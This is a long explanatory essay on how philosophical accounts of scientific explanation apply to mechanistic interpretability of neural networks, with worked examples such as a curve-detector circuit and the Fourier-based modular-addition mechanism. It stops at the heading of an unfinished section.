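# Explaining neural networks by their mechanisms without a unified theory of learning

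## What is there to explain in a trained network, and what could explain it?

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function with a great many adjustable numbers. Training sets those numbers. A program feeds the network examples, measures how badly it does, and adjusts every number slightly in the direction that would have improved the result. After enough rounds, the network can label photographs, predict the shape of a protein or hold a conversation in French. Nobody wrote down the steps it uses to do this. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) notes that developers need only design the training process, and that in almost all cases they do not understand the network it produces.

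There is also no general theory of deep learning. In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) expect one to arrive, but they concede that no unified framework yet explains why networks learn as well as they do, and that engineers found today's training methods largely by trial and error. Researchers still explain networks by tracing a piece of behaviour to parts inside the network, modelling some components and leaving out others, or fitting formulas to measured performance. Whether such an explanation is complete, provisional, or defective for lack of a theory depends a good deal on what one is trying to explain.

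### Layers, weights and training

Each unit in a network multiplies each of its input numbers by a weight, adds up the results together with a constant, and passes the sum through a simple nonlinear function. One common function turns negative sums into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. With this function, a unit with weights of 0.5 and −1 and a constant of 1 outputs 0 for inputs of 2 and 3, because 1 − 3 + 1 = −1. For inputs of 2 and 1, the sum is 1 − 1 + 1 = 1, so the unit outputs 1. Units side by side form a layer, and the outputs of one layer are the inputs to the next. Without the nonlinear function, fifty layers could do no more than a single layer, because a weighted sum of weighted sums is another weighted sum.

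The weights stay fixed once training ends, but the outputs of the units, called activations, change with the input. Roughly, the weights hold what the network has learned, and the activations are what it computes for a particular input.

A language model is a network that takes in text, cut into words or pieces of words, and outputs a probability for every possible next piece. Most language models are transformers, which alternate ordinary layers with layers of attention heads. The ordinary layers process each position in the text separately. An attention head brings information from earlier positions to the current one. It scores those positions for relevance, turns the scores into proportions that add up to one, and blends the information in those proportions. In "Marie lost her keys because she", a head working at "she" might draw mostly on "Marie". A large model has hundreds or thousands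 of heads.

Training needs a measure of error, the loss L, which is high when the network does badly on its examples. The usual method, gradient descent, repeats one update:

θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − η ∇L(θₜ)

Here θₜ stands for all the weights after t steps. The gradient ∇L gives, for each weight, how steeply the loss rises as that weight increases, and the learning rate η sets the size of the step. For example, if there is a single weight and the loss is (θ − 3)², the gradient at θ = 0 is −6. A learning rate of 0.1 then moves the weight to 0.6, the next step moves it to 1.08, and so on towards 3. In a real network, with millions or billions of weights, the loss has no such simple shape, and the final weights depend on the starting weights. The program draws the starting weights at random, and a number called the seed fixes those draws and the other random choices of the run. Two runs that differ only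 in their seed end with different weights. Fine-tuning continues the same procedure on new data, starting from a trained network, for instance to turn a general language model into one that drafts medical notes.

Simon and colleagues stress that anyone with the network can record every weight, activation and gradient, and that the rule driving the changes is known, which gives researchers more access to their subject than most sciences have. They think the obstacle is complexity, because the parts of the process interact nonlinearly across a huge number of dimensions and no one has yet found a simple description of the data. A complete record of the numbers therefore explains very little by itself.

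### Three questions about one sentence

A language model given the words "The capital of France is" will very probably continue with "Paris". People who ask why may want quite different explanations.

They may want to know why training produced a network that does this. The training text presumably contained many sentences pairing France with Paris. Making "Paris" more probable after such words lowered the loss, so the gradients moved the network's weights in that direction.

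Or they may want to know how the trained network gets from a country to its capital. An answer identifies parts of the network and describes what they do. In a hypothetical example, early layers add a range of facts about France to the activations at the word "France", and a head in a later layer picks out the capital and carries it to the end of the sentence, where the model makes its prediction.

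Or the question may be only about this output on this input. The answer might then be that the output depended on "France" and "capital" and hardly at all on "The". The model continues with "Rome" if "Italy" replaces "France".

Answering one of these questions does not answer the others. The explanation from training data would be just as true of a network that stored each capital as a separate fact in separate units as of one with general machinery for looking up the attributes of places. Swapping in "Italy" does not distinguish the two networks either, since both would answer "Rome". A full description of the look-up machinery does not explain why training produced it when separate storage would have fitted the same sentences. It may not even explain the particular output. If the prompt had opened with a paragraph about a weekend in Paris, the model might have copied the word from there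 without using the look-up machinery.

Research has divided along these lines. Sharkey and colleagues describe earlier research into why a model made a particular decision, which produced methods for scoring how much each part of an input contributed. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, which came later, ask how a model solves a whole class of problems. They study the internal mechanisms by which networks apply what they have learned to new cases. Simon and colleagues hope for a theory that starts from the training process. Philosophers have older terms for part of this division. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation* credits Wesley Salmon with distinguishing etiological explanation, which traces an event's causal history, from constitutive explanation, which describes the mechanisms inside a thing. The questions about training and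 about a single output are both etiological, though the causal history of an output may last only a fraction of a second. The question about computation is constitutive.

Treating the questions as one leads to mistakes, because a correct answer is weak evidence about how a network reached it. Sharkey and colleagues cite image models that recognise elephants more by the texture of their hide than by their shape, and others that identify fish partly by the fingers of the angler holding them. On ordinary photographs, such models appear to recognise things the way a person does.

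### What an explanation can consist of

A mechanism consists of parts whose organised activities together produce a phenomenon. In the greenhouse effect, for example, sunlight passes through the atmosphere and warms the ground, the ground gives off infrared radiation, and certain gases absorb that radiation on its way out. The arrangement matters as much as the parts, since the same gases locked underground would trap no heat. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science* (2015) traces how philosophers settled on roughly this definition. An early definition required the parts to interact according to causal laws, and another required the mechanism to run regularly from start to finish. Most philosophers now accept a version without either requirement, so a mechanism may work only once.

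A mechanism is always a mechanism for some phenomenon, and which parts belong to the mechanism depends on the phenomenon. One can ask for the mechanism by which a language model completes sentences about capitals, but it makes little sense to ask for *the* mechanism of the model. Most of the network may have no part in completing those sentences.

Single units and attention heads, the pieces in the blueprint, are the natural candidates for a network's parts, but Sharkey and colleagues report that both tend to respond to several unrelated things. Researchers therefore speak of features. A feature is a property of the input or of the computation that a network represents in its activations, such as "this word names a country", and it may be spread over many units. A circuit is a set of connected components that together carry out an identifiable computation. The imagined route from "France"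 to "Paris" would be a circuit, and the fact it carries would be a feature.

Researchers often have only a partial model, which accounts for some of a network's behaviour or components and leaves out the rest. Hodgkin and Huxley's famous model of the nerve impulse was also partial. It included channels that open and close in the cell membrane but did not specify the molecular machinery that opens them. The philosopher Carl Craver calls it a mechanism sketch and considers the omission a deficiency. Other philosophers reply that leaving out detail need not harm an explanation and sometimes improves it. A drug trial that shows only that a treatment works provides valuable causal knowledge but does not describe a mechanism at all.

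A law is a statement that holds across a wide class of systems and lets us derive results for cases nobody has yet observed. Newton's inverse-square law gives the gravitational force between any two bodies from their masses and the distance between them, even if nobody has measured it. Whether all explanation needs laws has long been disputed. With similar generality, a theory of learning would let us derive what a network learns and how well it performs from its architecture, data and training rule. Simon and colleagues foresee such a theory and call it learning mechanics.

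An empirical rule is a measured regularity, often a formula, that predicts well within a known range but that nobody has derived from a theory. Kepler's rules for the motion of the planets were empirical until Newton derived them. An example from machine learning is the set of curves that describe how a language model's loss falls as the model grows.

### Changing one thing to see what else changes

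Watching a network run shows which activations accompany which outputs, but not which activations affect those outputs. The philosopher James Woodward (2000) illustrates the difference with a barometer in *Explanation and Invariance in the Special Sciences*. Falling air pressure lowers the barometer's reading and also brings the storm, so the reading predicts the storm without causing it. If we tested this by setting the dial at random each day and holding it there, the storms would come and go as before.

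Fixing the dial in this way is an intervention. Under Woodward's definition, an intervention on X to test its effect on Y must change X and affect Y only through that change. A drug trial fails this condition if patients learn that they are getting the drug and recover partly because knowing this cheers them up.

Researchers can intervene on a network far more precisely than a physician can on a patient. An ablation removes a component, or replaces its output with a neutral value such as zero or its average over many inputs. If the model stops answering "Paris" when a certain head's output is set to zero, the cause may be the loss of information the head carried. The model may also fail because later layers never received that value in training and can't process it properly. A medical treatment can similarly help patients by cheering them up rather than through the mechanism being tested.

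Activation patching reduces the problem by using values that the network itself produces. Researchers run the model on "The capital of France is" and store its activations. They then run it on "The capital of Italy is", replacing the activation at one place with the stored one from the first run. If the answer moves from "Rome" towards "Paris", that place carries information that distinguishes the two countries. If the model's score for "Paris" is 4 above its score for "Rome" in the French run and 4 below it in the Italian run, a patch that makes the two scores equal has closed half the gap. By repeating this for every layer and position, researchers can map the route that the information takes through the network. They need further experiments to find out what each part does to that information.

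### Invariance and stability

Even if interventions show that changing a particular activation changes a particular output, that causal relation may hold only under some conditions. Woodward calls a relation invariant if it continues to hold when the cause itself changes, and stable if it continues to hold when background conditions change. Woodward (2001), in *Law and Explanation in Biology*, gives the example of a spring, which within limits pulls back with a force proportional to how far it has been stretched. This rule is invariant over a range of stretches because it still gives the right force when the spring is stretched further, up to the point where the metal deforms. It is also stable across ordinary surroundings, such as a kitchen or a garage, but it fails in extreme heat or cold.

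The literature uses these terms inconsistently. Blanchard, Vasilyeva and Lombrozo (2018), in *Stability, Breadth and Guidance*, observe that Woodward sometimes uses "invariance" for both, and the blog post *Invariance and Distinctions Within Causation* does the same. The distinction matters because stability alone doesn't show that a relationship is causal. Woodward's example is that all the coins in Bill Clinton's pocket on a certain day in 1999 were dimes. That would have stayed true whatever the position of Mars or the weather in Paris, but putting a penny into the pocket would not have turned it into a dime. Similarly, an activation may accompany the right answer across ten thousand prompts without causing it.

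Both properties come in degrees, and a claim can be made more stable in at least two ways. Blanchard and colleagues compare "high cholesterol causes heart disease" with "high low-density cholesterol causes heart disease". The second is more stable because it states a condition that the first depended on but left out. They also compare a gene for bungee-jumping with a gene for risk-taking. The risk-taking claim is more stable because it describes the effect more broadly, so it also covers people who have nowhere to bungee-jump. A researcher whose "France" head fails on some prompts can likewise add the missing condition or find a broader description of what the head does.

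Several kinds of stability matter for networks, and a mechanism may have one and lack another. A mechanism is stable over inputs if the parts that produced "Paris" also produce the answer when the prompt is reworded, written in Polish, or placed at the end of a long document. (Replacing France with Italy tests invariance instead, since the country is the cause under study.) Stability over time concerns training, because a stored network's computation does not change. A mechanism is stable in this sense if the parts that do a job at one stage of training still do it at a later one.

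We also need to explain how a network responds to damage. If researchers remove the head that carries the capital, the model may still answer "Paris" because other components take over. The behaviour then survives without the original mechanism, so any report of stability under damage has to specify which of the two it concerns. Further training raises the same issue in practice. Fine-tuning can alter weights throughout the network, and a model that gives the same answers afterwards may not reach them in the same way, so anyone who inspected the mechanism beforehand can't assume their findings still hold.

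Finally, a mechanism may or may not recur across separately trained networks, such as runs that differ only in their seed. On Woodward's account, a causal relation that explains how one system behaves must hold under interventions on that system, but it need not hold in any other. He remarks that a generalisation about a particular kind of neural circuit can be explanatory even if few other organisms have the circuit. By the same reasoning, a circuit found in only one language model can still explain that model, though it would not support the kind of general statement about language models that a theory of learning would have to consist of.

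## Must an explanation be derived from general laws?

Carl Hempel and Paul Oppenheim argued in 1948 that we explain an event by deriving it from general laws. This view, which dominated the philosophy of science in the middle of the twentieth century, is much stricter than Woodward's. A circuit in one network is not a general law, so if Hempel was right, researchers without a theory of learning have so far described networks without explaining them.

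### Hempel's model and the flagpole

Hempel called an explanation derived from general laws deductive-nomological, from *nomos*, the Greek word for law. Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher (2020), in *What is Interpretability?*, give two conditions for such an explanation. First, it must be a sound deductive argument, so its premises are true and its conclusion follows from them. Second, at least one premise must be a law without which the argument fails. In their example, a steel ball bearing starts to move across a flat table because magnetic fields attract all ferrous metals (the law) and someone has just brought a magnet close (the particular fact). Hempel later added a statistical version for cases where the law gives only a probability, as when a mutated BRCA1 gene explains a patient's breast cancer.

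He held that a finite list of particular facts never qualifies as a law, however briefly one states it, a rule Páez points to in *Axe the X in XAI*. The statement that all the coins in Bill Clinton's pocket are dimes fails this test because it is short for a statement about each coin.

The best-known problem for the model is the example of a flagpole and its shadow. Suppose a pole is 10 metres high and the sun is 45 degrees above the horizon. Because light travels in straight lines, the shadow's length is the pole's height divided by the tangent of the sun's angle, which is 10 metres. This derivation explains the shadow's length. We can use the same law to derive the pole's height from the shadow's length and the sun's angle, and this argument is just as sound. But nobody thinks the shadow explains the pole's height, which was presumably chosen by whoever ordered the pole.

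Hochstein's *Mechanistic Mayhem* adds two other cases. In the first, a man takes birth-control pills and doesn't become pregnant. It may be true in general that people who take the pills don't become pregnant, but that has nothing to do with why he didn't. In the second, we explain that opium put someone to sleep by the general truth that opium puts people to sleep, which only repeats the claim. It is easy to make this mistake with networks. "The model answered 'Paris' because it reliably gives the right capital" has the form of an explanation but, like the one about opium, mostly restates what it is meant to explain.

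The derivations in these cases are valid, but they don't show what depends on what. Woodward's interventions show the direction of dependence in the flagpole case. Cutting a metre off the pole shortens the shadow to nine metres, but shortening the shadow by shining a lamp on its end doesn't change the pole's height.

### From laws to mechanisms

Philosophers who studied biology had another reason to seek a different account of explanation: biologists explain a great deal but rarely derive any of it from laws. To explain how a cell makes a protein, a textbook describes, usually with a diagram, how a strand of messenger RNA binds to a ribosome, how carrier molecules bring amino acids, and how the ribosome moves along the strand until it releases the finished chain. This explanation could be rewritten as a deduction, but that would add nothing a biologist wanted.

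The new accounts of mechanism gave up laws gradually. In Stuart Glennan's 1996 definition, the parts of a mechanism still interacted according to "direct causal laws". In 2002 he replaced the laws with generalisations that are invariant in Woodward's sense. Peter Machamer, Lindley Darden and Carl Craver (2000) described mechanisms as entities and activities that produce regular changes from a starting condition to a finishing one, which in the protein example would be from the binding of the RNA to the release of the chain. William Bechtel and Adele Abrahamsen (2005) defined a mechanism as a structure that performs a function through its parts, their operations and their organisation, without mentioning laws or regular changes.

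According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Hempel's model counts any sound argument from true laws and conditions as a complete explanation, so a partial explanation makes little sense under it. A description of a mechanism, however, can be more or less complete, and how complete it needs to be depends on what someone wants it for. A partial account of a network might therefore be a real explanation, even with gaps.

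If Nancy Cartwright is right, physics is in much the same position as biology, and mechanisms are not just a stopgap for sciences too messy to have proper laws. Her example in *The Dethronement of Laws in Science*, taken from an exchange between other philosophers, is the law of thermal expansion, which relates the lengthening of a metal bar to its rise in temperature. The law fails if someone is hammering one end of the bar, or if a rigid casing holds it on four sides, and the list of exceptions has no obvious end. Defenders of universal laws reply that they can cover the whole list by saying the law holds exactly when no external stresses act on the bar. Cartwright answers that "stress" is precise only where physicists have rules for assigning forces, and they have no rule that leads from "somebody is hammering the bar" to a particular stress. If the word just means whatever spoils the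 prediction, the law has no exceptions but no longer predicts anything.

Cartwright concludes that the laws we have good evidence for hold in special surroundings, which people have often worked hard to build. To test general relativity with gyroscopes in orbit, physicists and engineers spent over twenty years removing every other cause that might tilt the gyroscopes. She uses the term "nomological machine" for an arrangement that gives rise to a regularity. Pressing a lever on a toaster produces toast, while pressing one on the floor of a car makes the car move, because the levers are connected to different machinery. Such regularities fail when the machine breaks, as when pigs eat acorns that would have grown into oaks.

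Cartwright's opponents can always say that nature is lawful throughout and that our knowledge is patchy. Cartwright replies that the evidence gives no reason to prefer this view, which is fair but doesn't refute them. We can set that dispute aside for neural networks, because simple arithmetic describes everything that happens in the computation and nothing outside that description interferes. But the regularities that interest people still hold only under particular arrangements, as Cartwright describes. A model that correctly completes "The capital of X is" for a hundred countries does so because of how its weights are arranged, and careless fine-tuning could end that regularity.

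If a stable arrangement of parts explains the regularity, what makes the arrangement stable? Bert Leuridan argued in 2010 that mechanisms can't replace laws, because every mechanism relies on regular behaviour in its parts. He meant laws in the philosopher Sandra Mitchell's modest sense of useful regularities. Holly Andersen also defended regularity, though she allowed that it comes in several kinds and degrees. She argued that mechanisms without any regularity couldn't supply the generalisations that scientific explanations use. Replying to Leuridan, Carl Craver and Marie Kaiser agreed that sciences of mechanisms use generalisations but found the point uninteresting. They thought he hadn't shown that every causal claim depends on a law.

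A stored network easily has the regularity that Leuridan and Andersen want, but its regularities may hold only for that network. Hempel and the mechanists therefore disagree about whether an explanation must appeal to anything that holds beyond the system it explains.

### Does complexity spoil an explanation?

Philosophers debated this question in an exchange about a single medical program. Erasmus and colleagues reject the common assumption in machine learning that more accurate networks are less explainable because they are more complex. They argue that complexity does not stop something from being an explanation under any of four accounts: Hempel's deductive model, his statistical model, the mechanists' account, and Wesley Salmon's view that we explain an event by tracing the causal processes that meet to produce it, as when two sound waves cancel each other in a pair of headphones. On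 the deductive model, for example, an event that follows from a law and some facts still follows when we replace the law with a hundred narrower laws that jointly entail it, although the argument becomes harder to read.

Erasmus and colleagues use the example of a program, developed by researchers at MIT and Massachusetts General Hospital, that classifies breast density in X-ray images. It uses ResNet-18, a standard type of image network, and in some tests sorts images into fatty, scattered, heterogeneous and dense. Suppose it classifies an image as dense. To give a deductive-nomological explanation, Erasmus and colleagues would list every weight and connection in the network, the rule that the program reports the most probable class, and the numbers that encode this particular image. The classification follows logically from these premises. The argument would be unreadable, but they distinguish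 explanation from understanding and think that complexity harms only understanding. They use "interpretation" to mean turning one explanation into another that people can understand better.

Prasetya (2022), in *ANNs and Unifying Explanations*, accepts all this for the four accounts but adds a fifth, on which complexity does matter. According to the philosopher Philip Kitcher, science explains by unifying. Scientists use the same few patterns of argument to derive many phenomena, so they have to accept fewer facts without explanation. A pattern is an argument with blanks in it, together with instructions for filling them. Newton's laws provide one set of such patterns. We fill in masses, positions, velocities and forces, and derive the orbits of the planets, the path of a cannonball and the tides.

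Kitcher judges a set of patterns by the range of conclusions it yields, how few patterns it needs, and its stringency, which is how tightly the instructions restrict what may go into the blanks. Without stringency, unification would be too easy. "All A are B; this is an A; so this is a B" fits almost any subject because its blanks accept almost any words.

The breast-density program does well on stringency, because the blanks in its first layer accept only numbers that encode an image. Prasetya rates it lower on range because it does one job on one kind of picture. This is a little harsh, since the program's output for any image can be derived from its weights. If we want to explain the program's behaviour, the weights cover all of it, though the same premises could not be reused for another program.

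The number of premises is a more serious problem. If each weight is a premise, a network with seventeen convolutional layers, which pass small filters across the image, needs an enormous number of them. Joining them all with "and" to make one premise doesn't solve the problem. Prasetya concludes that the program offers no unifying explanation unless we can derive the weights from a smaller set of principles. A theory of learning would be meant to provide those principles, so on Kitcher's account its absence would be a real defect.

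In their rejoinder, Erasmus and Brunet (2022), in *Interpretability and Unification*, concede that piling up premises about one network can make a body of explanations less unified. They deny that the arguments in it thereby stop being explanations, since they still belong to a set that unifies our beliefs to some degree. Here they read Kitcher leniently. His own answer to the flagpole was that arguments from shadows to heights belong to a less unifying set than arguments from how objects came to be made, and therefore don't explain. If membership of a less unifying set is good enough, the shadow is back to explaining the pole. (Many critics doubt that Kitcher's ranking solves the problem anyway, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy counts the flagpole against him as well as against Hempel.)

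Erasmus and Brunet also say that unification is a virtue of theories, so one shouldn't look for it in the explanation of a single output. AI may not have had a theorist like Newton, but they think its theory is already somewhat unified. Gradient descent figures in the analysis of many systems. ResNet-18 can sort ordinary photographs into more than a thousand categories and can also grade breast tissue. A simple decision tree can approximate many different networks. These unify how people build and study networks, but it is less clear that they unify explanations of what networks do. A breast-density classifier and a network that recognises dog breeds may share a layout, but they have different weights, and the weights made Prasetya's list of premises so long.

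### Are there laws or mechanisms in a network at all?

Páez thinks the exchange started from a mistake, because none of the four accounts applies to networks. If an explanation is whatever produces an output, the claim that every output has one is trivial. If an explanation is a true account that somebody can state, he thinks the claim is false.

Some of his reasons are better than others. He maintains that nobody can verify which weights a network is using, because many settings of the weights fit the training data equally well. Even if they do, a trained network's weights are stored in a file, and anyone who has the file can read them. A hospital that rents the program may not have the file, but that depends on its contract. He is right that even someone who can read the weights will struggle to connect them with the image, because the network is nonlinear and the effect of changing one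 pixel depends on the values of the others.

Páez makes a deeper point about laws when he writes that a trained model contains nothing general. Hempel refused to call a conjunction of particular facts a law, and a table of weights looks like such a conjunction. Earlier in the same chapter, however, Páez compares a model to a law of nature because it covers infinitely many pairs of inputs and outputs. Both remarks have some merit. A trained network is general over its inputs, but it is also one particular object trained on one set of pictures, so it does not fit easily into Hempel's model of explanation.

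Páez rejects the mechanistic accounts too. He argues that the units of a network pass numbers to each other, so talk of causes between them is only an analogy with the brain. The real causes, he says, operate in the computer's circuits, but each run may use different hardware, and nobody could match voltages to the steps of the calculation in an illuminating way.

Strict mechanists would agree with part of this, since they want a full account of the physical parts. Rabiza, in *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI*, calls a description of a network a mechanism sketch, the term Craver used for Hodgkin and Huxley's model of the nerve impulse. The missing physical detail matters less for a network, because someone who asks why a scan was classified as "dense" seldom wants to know about transistors, whereas physiologists did want to know about the molecular machinery that Hodgkin and Huxley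 left out. Rabiza makes an exception for cases where the speed of the hardware affects the result. A network's parts can perform the same functions on different chips, provided that each chip keeps the relevant states distinct and combines them in the right way.

Woodward's account of causation also makes Páez's objection seem weaker. Setting a unit's output to zero in a running program physically changes the computer and may change the answer on the screen as a result, so it is an intervention in the ordinary sense. Páez himself remarks that a counterfactual theory of this kind would suit networks better than the accounts he criticises.

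He thinks researchers should aim for understanding instead of explanation, and he treats understanding as a practical success. Someone understands a system if they can use what they know, for instance to say what would have happened in other circumstances or to repair a fault. He therefore accepts accounts that aren't strictly true, as long as they are true enough for their users. Erasmus and colleagues could accept much of this, since they never claimed that a list of weights gives anyone understanding. The two sides disagree about whether the list counts as an explanation, but they agree that it isn't what people are looking for.

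### A derivation that enlightens nobody

Anyone who has a neural network's weights can compute any of its outputs exactly, but doing so usually gives them no insight into the network. Other sciences rarely have to choose between a perfect derivation and an insight, because they seldom have the perfect derivation. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, compare the position of researchers who study networks to that of a physicist who could see every particle in the universe and move any of them at will.

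Deriving a network's outputs one at a time can miss the pattern they share. For example, a small network feeds a number x to two units, one with a weight of 1 and the other with a weight of −1. Each unit turns negative results into zero, and the network outputs the sum of the two. For an input of −3, the first unit computes −3 and gives 0, the second computes 3 and gives 3, and the output is 3. For an input of 5, the units give 5 and 0, so the output is 5. Both derivations are complete, but someone could produce many more like them before noticing that the network drops the minus sign from negative numbers and leaves other numbers unchanged.

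For most networks, we could add a general law to the derivation. The rule of gradient descent applies to any network trained with it and mentions no particular object. Given that rule, the training data, the seed and enough care about rounding, somebody could repeat the training run to obtain the weights, then use the weights and an image to obtain the word "dense". This argument starts from a short, general rule and many particular facts, much as Hempel wanted. One can object that engineers chose the rule, so it isn't a law of nature. But even if we count it as one, the derivation is only longer and just as opaque. Adding a law doesn't help unless it lets us skip most of the steps.

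Ayonrinde and Jaburi emphasise skipping steps. They draw on the idea that to understand some data is to have a compressed version from which one could reproduce the data or predict more of it. An equation with a few starting values can replace an endless table of a pendulum's position at every moment. The description "it drops the minus sign" does the same for the little network. Compression alone isn't enough for understanding, as they acknowledge, since zipping a document makes the file smaller without helping anyone understand it. They want compressions that people can grasp and use.

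Even a short description that people can understand may leave out how the network works. Consider a second network with a single unit, whose weight is 2. Like the units in the first network, this unit turns negative results into zero. The network then subtracts the original input from the unit's output. For 5 this gives 10 − 5 = 5, and for −3 it gives 0 + 3 = 3, so the description "drops the minus sign" fits both networks. But with an input of 5, the first network gives 0 if we remove its unit with weight 1, while the second gives −5 if we remove its only unit. To predict these outputs, we have to know each network's parts and how they combine.

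Ayonrinde and Jaburi call an account behaviourally faithful if it produces the same outputs as the network, and explanatorily faithful to the extent that its intermediate steps also match the network's activations, layer by layer. The workings of the second network would be only a behaviourally faithful account of the first. This also shows the risk in Páez's willingness to settle for what is true enough, because an account of the wrong workings would still predict the outputs but would mislead anyone trying to repair the network.

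The exact derivation does not give a description much shorter than the calculation itself, whereas a description of a mechanism can be much shorter and still true of the parts. The vision scientist David Marr distinguished three levels at which a system can be described, namely what it computes and why, the procedure it uses, and the physical realisation of that procedure. Ayonrinde and Jaburi say that researchers already know essentially everything about the lowest level of a neural network, the multiplications, but lack descriptions at the other two.

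A short description of a network may not always exist. A network that has memorised randomly labelled examples contains no general rule for sorting them, and the best account of its answers might be almost as long as the list of examples. Ayonrinde and Jaburi hope to explain only networks that generalise to new cases. They conjecture that people can understand the procedures such networks learn, and they think mechanistic interpretability can't succeed if the conjecture is false.

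### Taking a network apart as a biologist would

Kästner and Crook (2024), in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, argue that researchers should investigate complex networks the way biologists investigate organisms. They accept that methods for explaining single outputs are useful, but think that no number of these methods can explain how the system works as a whole.

Kästner and Crook illustrate the gap with CLIP, an image model trained to predict which text accompanied which picture on the internet. If someone sticks a paper label reading "phone" on an apple, CLIP may classify the apple as a phone. They say that ordinary reliability tests had not revealed this weakness. A method that highlights the influential parts of an image would correctly mark the label but would not explain why the model relies on the writing instead of the fruit. Researchers who studied the inside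 of the model found units that respond both to pictures of a thing and to its written name. Knowing about these units makes the mistake unsurprising and leads one to expect similar ones, such as classifying a chair as a piano when "piano" is written on it.

The exact derivation from pixels and weights would also have yielded "phone", but it would not have covered the chair. The account in terms of the units does cover it, without any general law about image models. It also does fairly well by Kitcher's standards, since one fact about CLIP applies to a wide range of labels and objects. The account is incomplete, however, because units that respond to both words and pictures explain how writing can count as evidence for a phone, but not why that evidence outweighs the visible apple. Explaining that would require tracing the connections from these units to the output.

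Kästner and Crook want to borrow the strategies of decomposition, localisation and recomposition, which philosophers of mechanism have described in the life sciences. Decomposition means breaking a capacity down into simpler ones, and localisation means working out which part of the system performs each of them. Recomposition means rebuilding the system from what researchers have learned, to see whether it works.

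Chris Olah and colleagues did all three with InceptionV1, a network that classifies photographs. For each unit in the early layers, they generated an image that activated it as strongly as possible, then sorted the units into families by what these images contained. One family seemed to detect curves. The team traced the connections backwards and found that units responding to small striped patches feed units that respond to lines and rough curves, which feed the curve detectors. The circuit spans five layers and has about 50,000 parameters, but a few sentences are enough to describe it.

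An image that excites a unit can mislead the person looking at it, so the team also tested the curve detectors on natural photographs. The units might still have been recognising a few particular curved objects, but tests with artificial curves in various colours, some filled and some not, ruled this out. One of the researchers then used the description to set the weights of a blank network by hand, and this network responded to test images much as the original did. This shows that the description is detailed enough to reproduce much of the detectors' behaviour. A description that only gave a plausible account of the pictures would probably have failed this test.

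Curves are a small part of recognising a photograph, and the problem is much bigger for large models such as GPT-3, a language model from 2020 with 175 billion parameters. Kästner and Crook reply that nobody needs to inspect the parameters one at a time, because the same patterns recur in many places and a fairly abstract description is often enough. They answer the objection that biologists still don't understand the brain by arguing that researchers can record everything in a network and repeat any experiment exactly. They also expect people to invent new concepts where the existing ones don't fit. Rabiza is more cautious about finding such concepts, since networks often rely on subtle statistical features that people have no words for. He adds that a list of what each part does may not reveal the rule that the whole system follows.

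Explaining one circuit also takes a great deal of skilled work, and companies release new models faster than anyone can analyze the old ones. Kästner and Crook think the work may prove useful sooner than it seems, because what researchers learn about one language model may apply to others. This would be true only if networks that do similar work tend to have similar mechanisms, and researchers cannot establish that by studying a single network.

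## What does a fully worked-out mechanism in a small network explain?

*Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) studies a network small enough to explain as a whole, unlike the work on curve detectors. The network is a transformer with one layer of four attention heads and 512 ordinary units. It does addition modulo 113, which means it adds two numbers from 0 to 112 and starts again from 0 when the sum reaches 113. Hours on a clock add in the same way, so 5 hours after 9 o'clock is 2 o'clock.

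There are 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible sums. Nanda and colleagues trained the network on 30% of them and tested it on the rest, where it eventually became almost perfect. The inputs were 113 arbitrary symbols, with nothing to show that 6 comes after 5, so any arithmetic the network does came from training.

### Adding by turning

Suppose we space the numbers 0 to p − 1 evenly around a circle. Adding 5 then means moving five places around the circle, and the place after p − 1 is 0, as addition modulo p requires. The number a has coordinates cos(2πa/p) and sin(2πa/p). We can also multiply every angle by a whole number k, called the frequency, so that consecutive numbers lie k places apart.

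The network first converts a and b into the cosines and sines of 2πka/p and 2πkb/p, for a handful of frequencies. The attention heads and units then combine them according to two identities from school trigonometry:

cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y

sin(x + y) = sin x cos y + cos x sin y

This gives the position of a + b on the circle. Finally, for every possible answer c, the output weights use the same kind of identity to turn back by c places, and add up the results over the frequencies:

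score(c) = Σₖ cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p)

A cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when the angle is a whole number of turns. For a prime such as 113, that happens only when c is the right answer.

We can do this by hand for p = 7, a = 3 and b = 5. The sum is 8, so the right answer is 1 modulo 7. At frequency 1, 3 has cosine −0.901 and sine 0.434, and 5 has cosine −0.223 and sine −0.975. The first identity gives (−0.901)(−0.223) − (0.434)(−0.975) = 0.62, and the second gives 0.78. These are the coordinates of 1 on the circle. Rotating back by the angle of each possible answer gives the scores below, which also include those for frequency 2.

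| Answer c | Frequency 1 | Frequency 2 | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.62 | −0.22 | 0.40 |
| **1** | **1.00** | **1.00** | **2.00** |
| 2 | 0.62 | −0.22 | 0.40 |
| 3 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −1.12 |
| 4 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.28 |
| 5 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.28 |
| 6 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −1.12 |

With frequency 1 alone, the right answer scores 1.00 and the nearest wrong answers, 0 and 2, each score 0.62. With both frequencies, the right answer scores 2.00 and those two each score 0.40. The right answer gains 1 at every frequency because its angle is zero, and multiplying zero by the frequency leaves it at zero. A wrong answer's angle changes with the frequency. The answers 0 and 2 are 51 degrees off at frequency 1 but 103 degrees off at frequency 2, where their cosine is negative and cancels part of their score from frequency 1.

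With 113 numbers on the circle, a single frequency is nearly useless, since the right answer scores 1 and the closest wrong answer scores 0.998. The network that Nanda and colleagues studied in most detail uses frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. Frequency 14 barely separates the right answer from the one eight places away, but frequency 35 gives that wrong answer a score of −0.99. If we add all five with equal weight, the right answer scores 5 and the highest-scoring wrong answer about 2.6. The choice of frequencies matters, because with frequencies 1 to 5 a number adjacent to the right answer would have scored 4.92.

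### Evidence from the weights and from ablation

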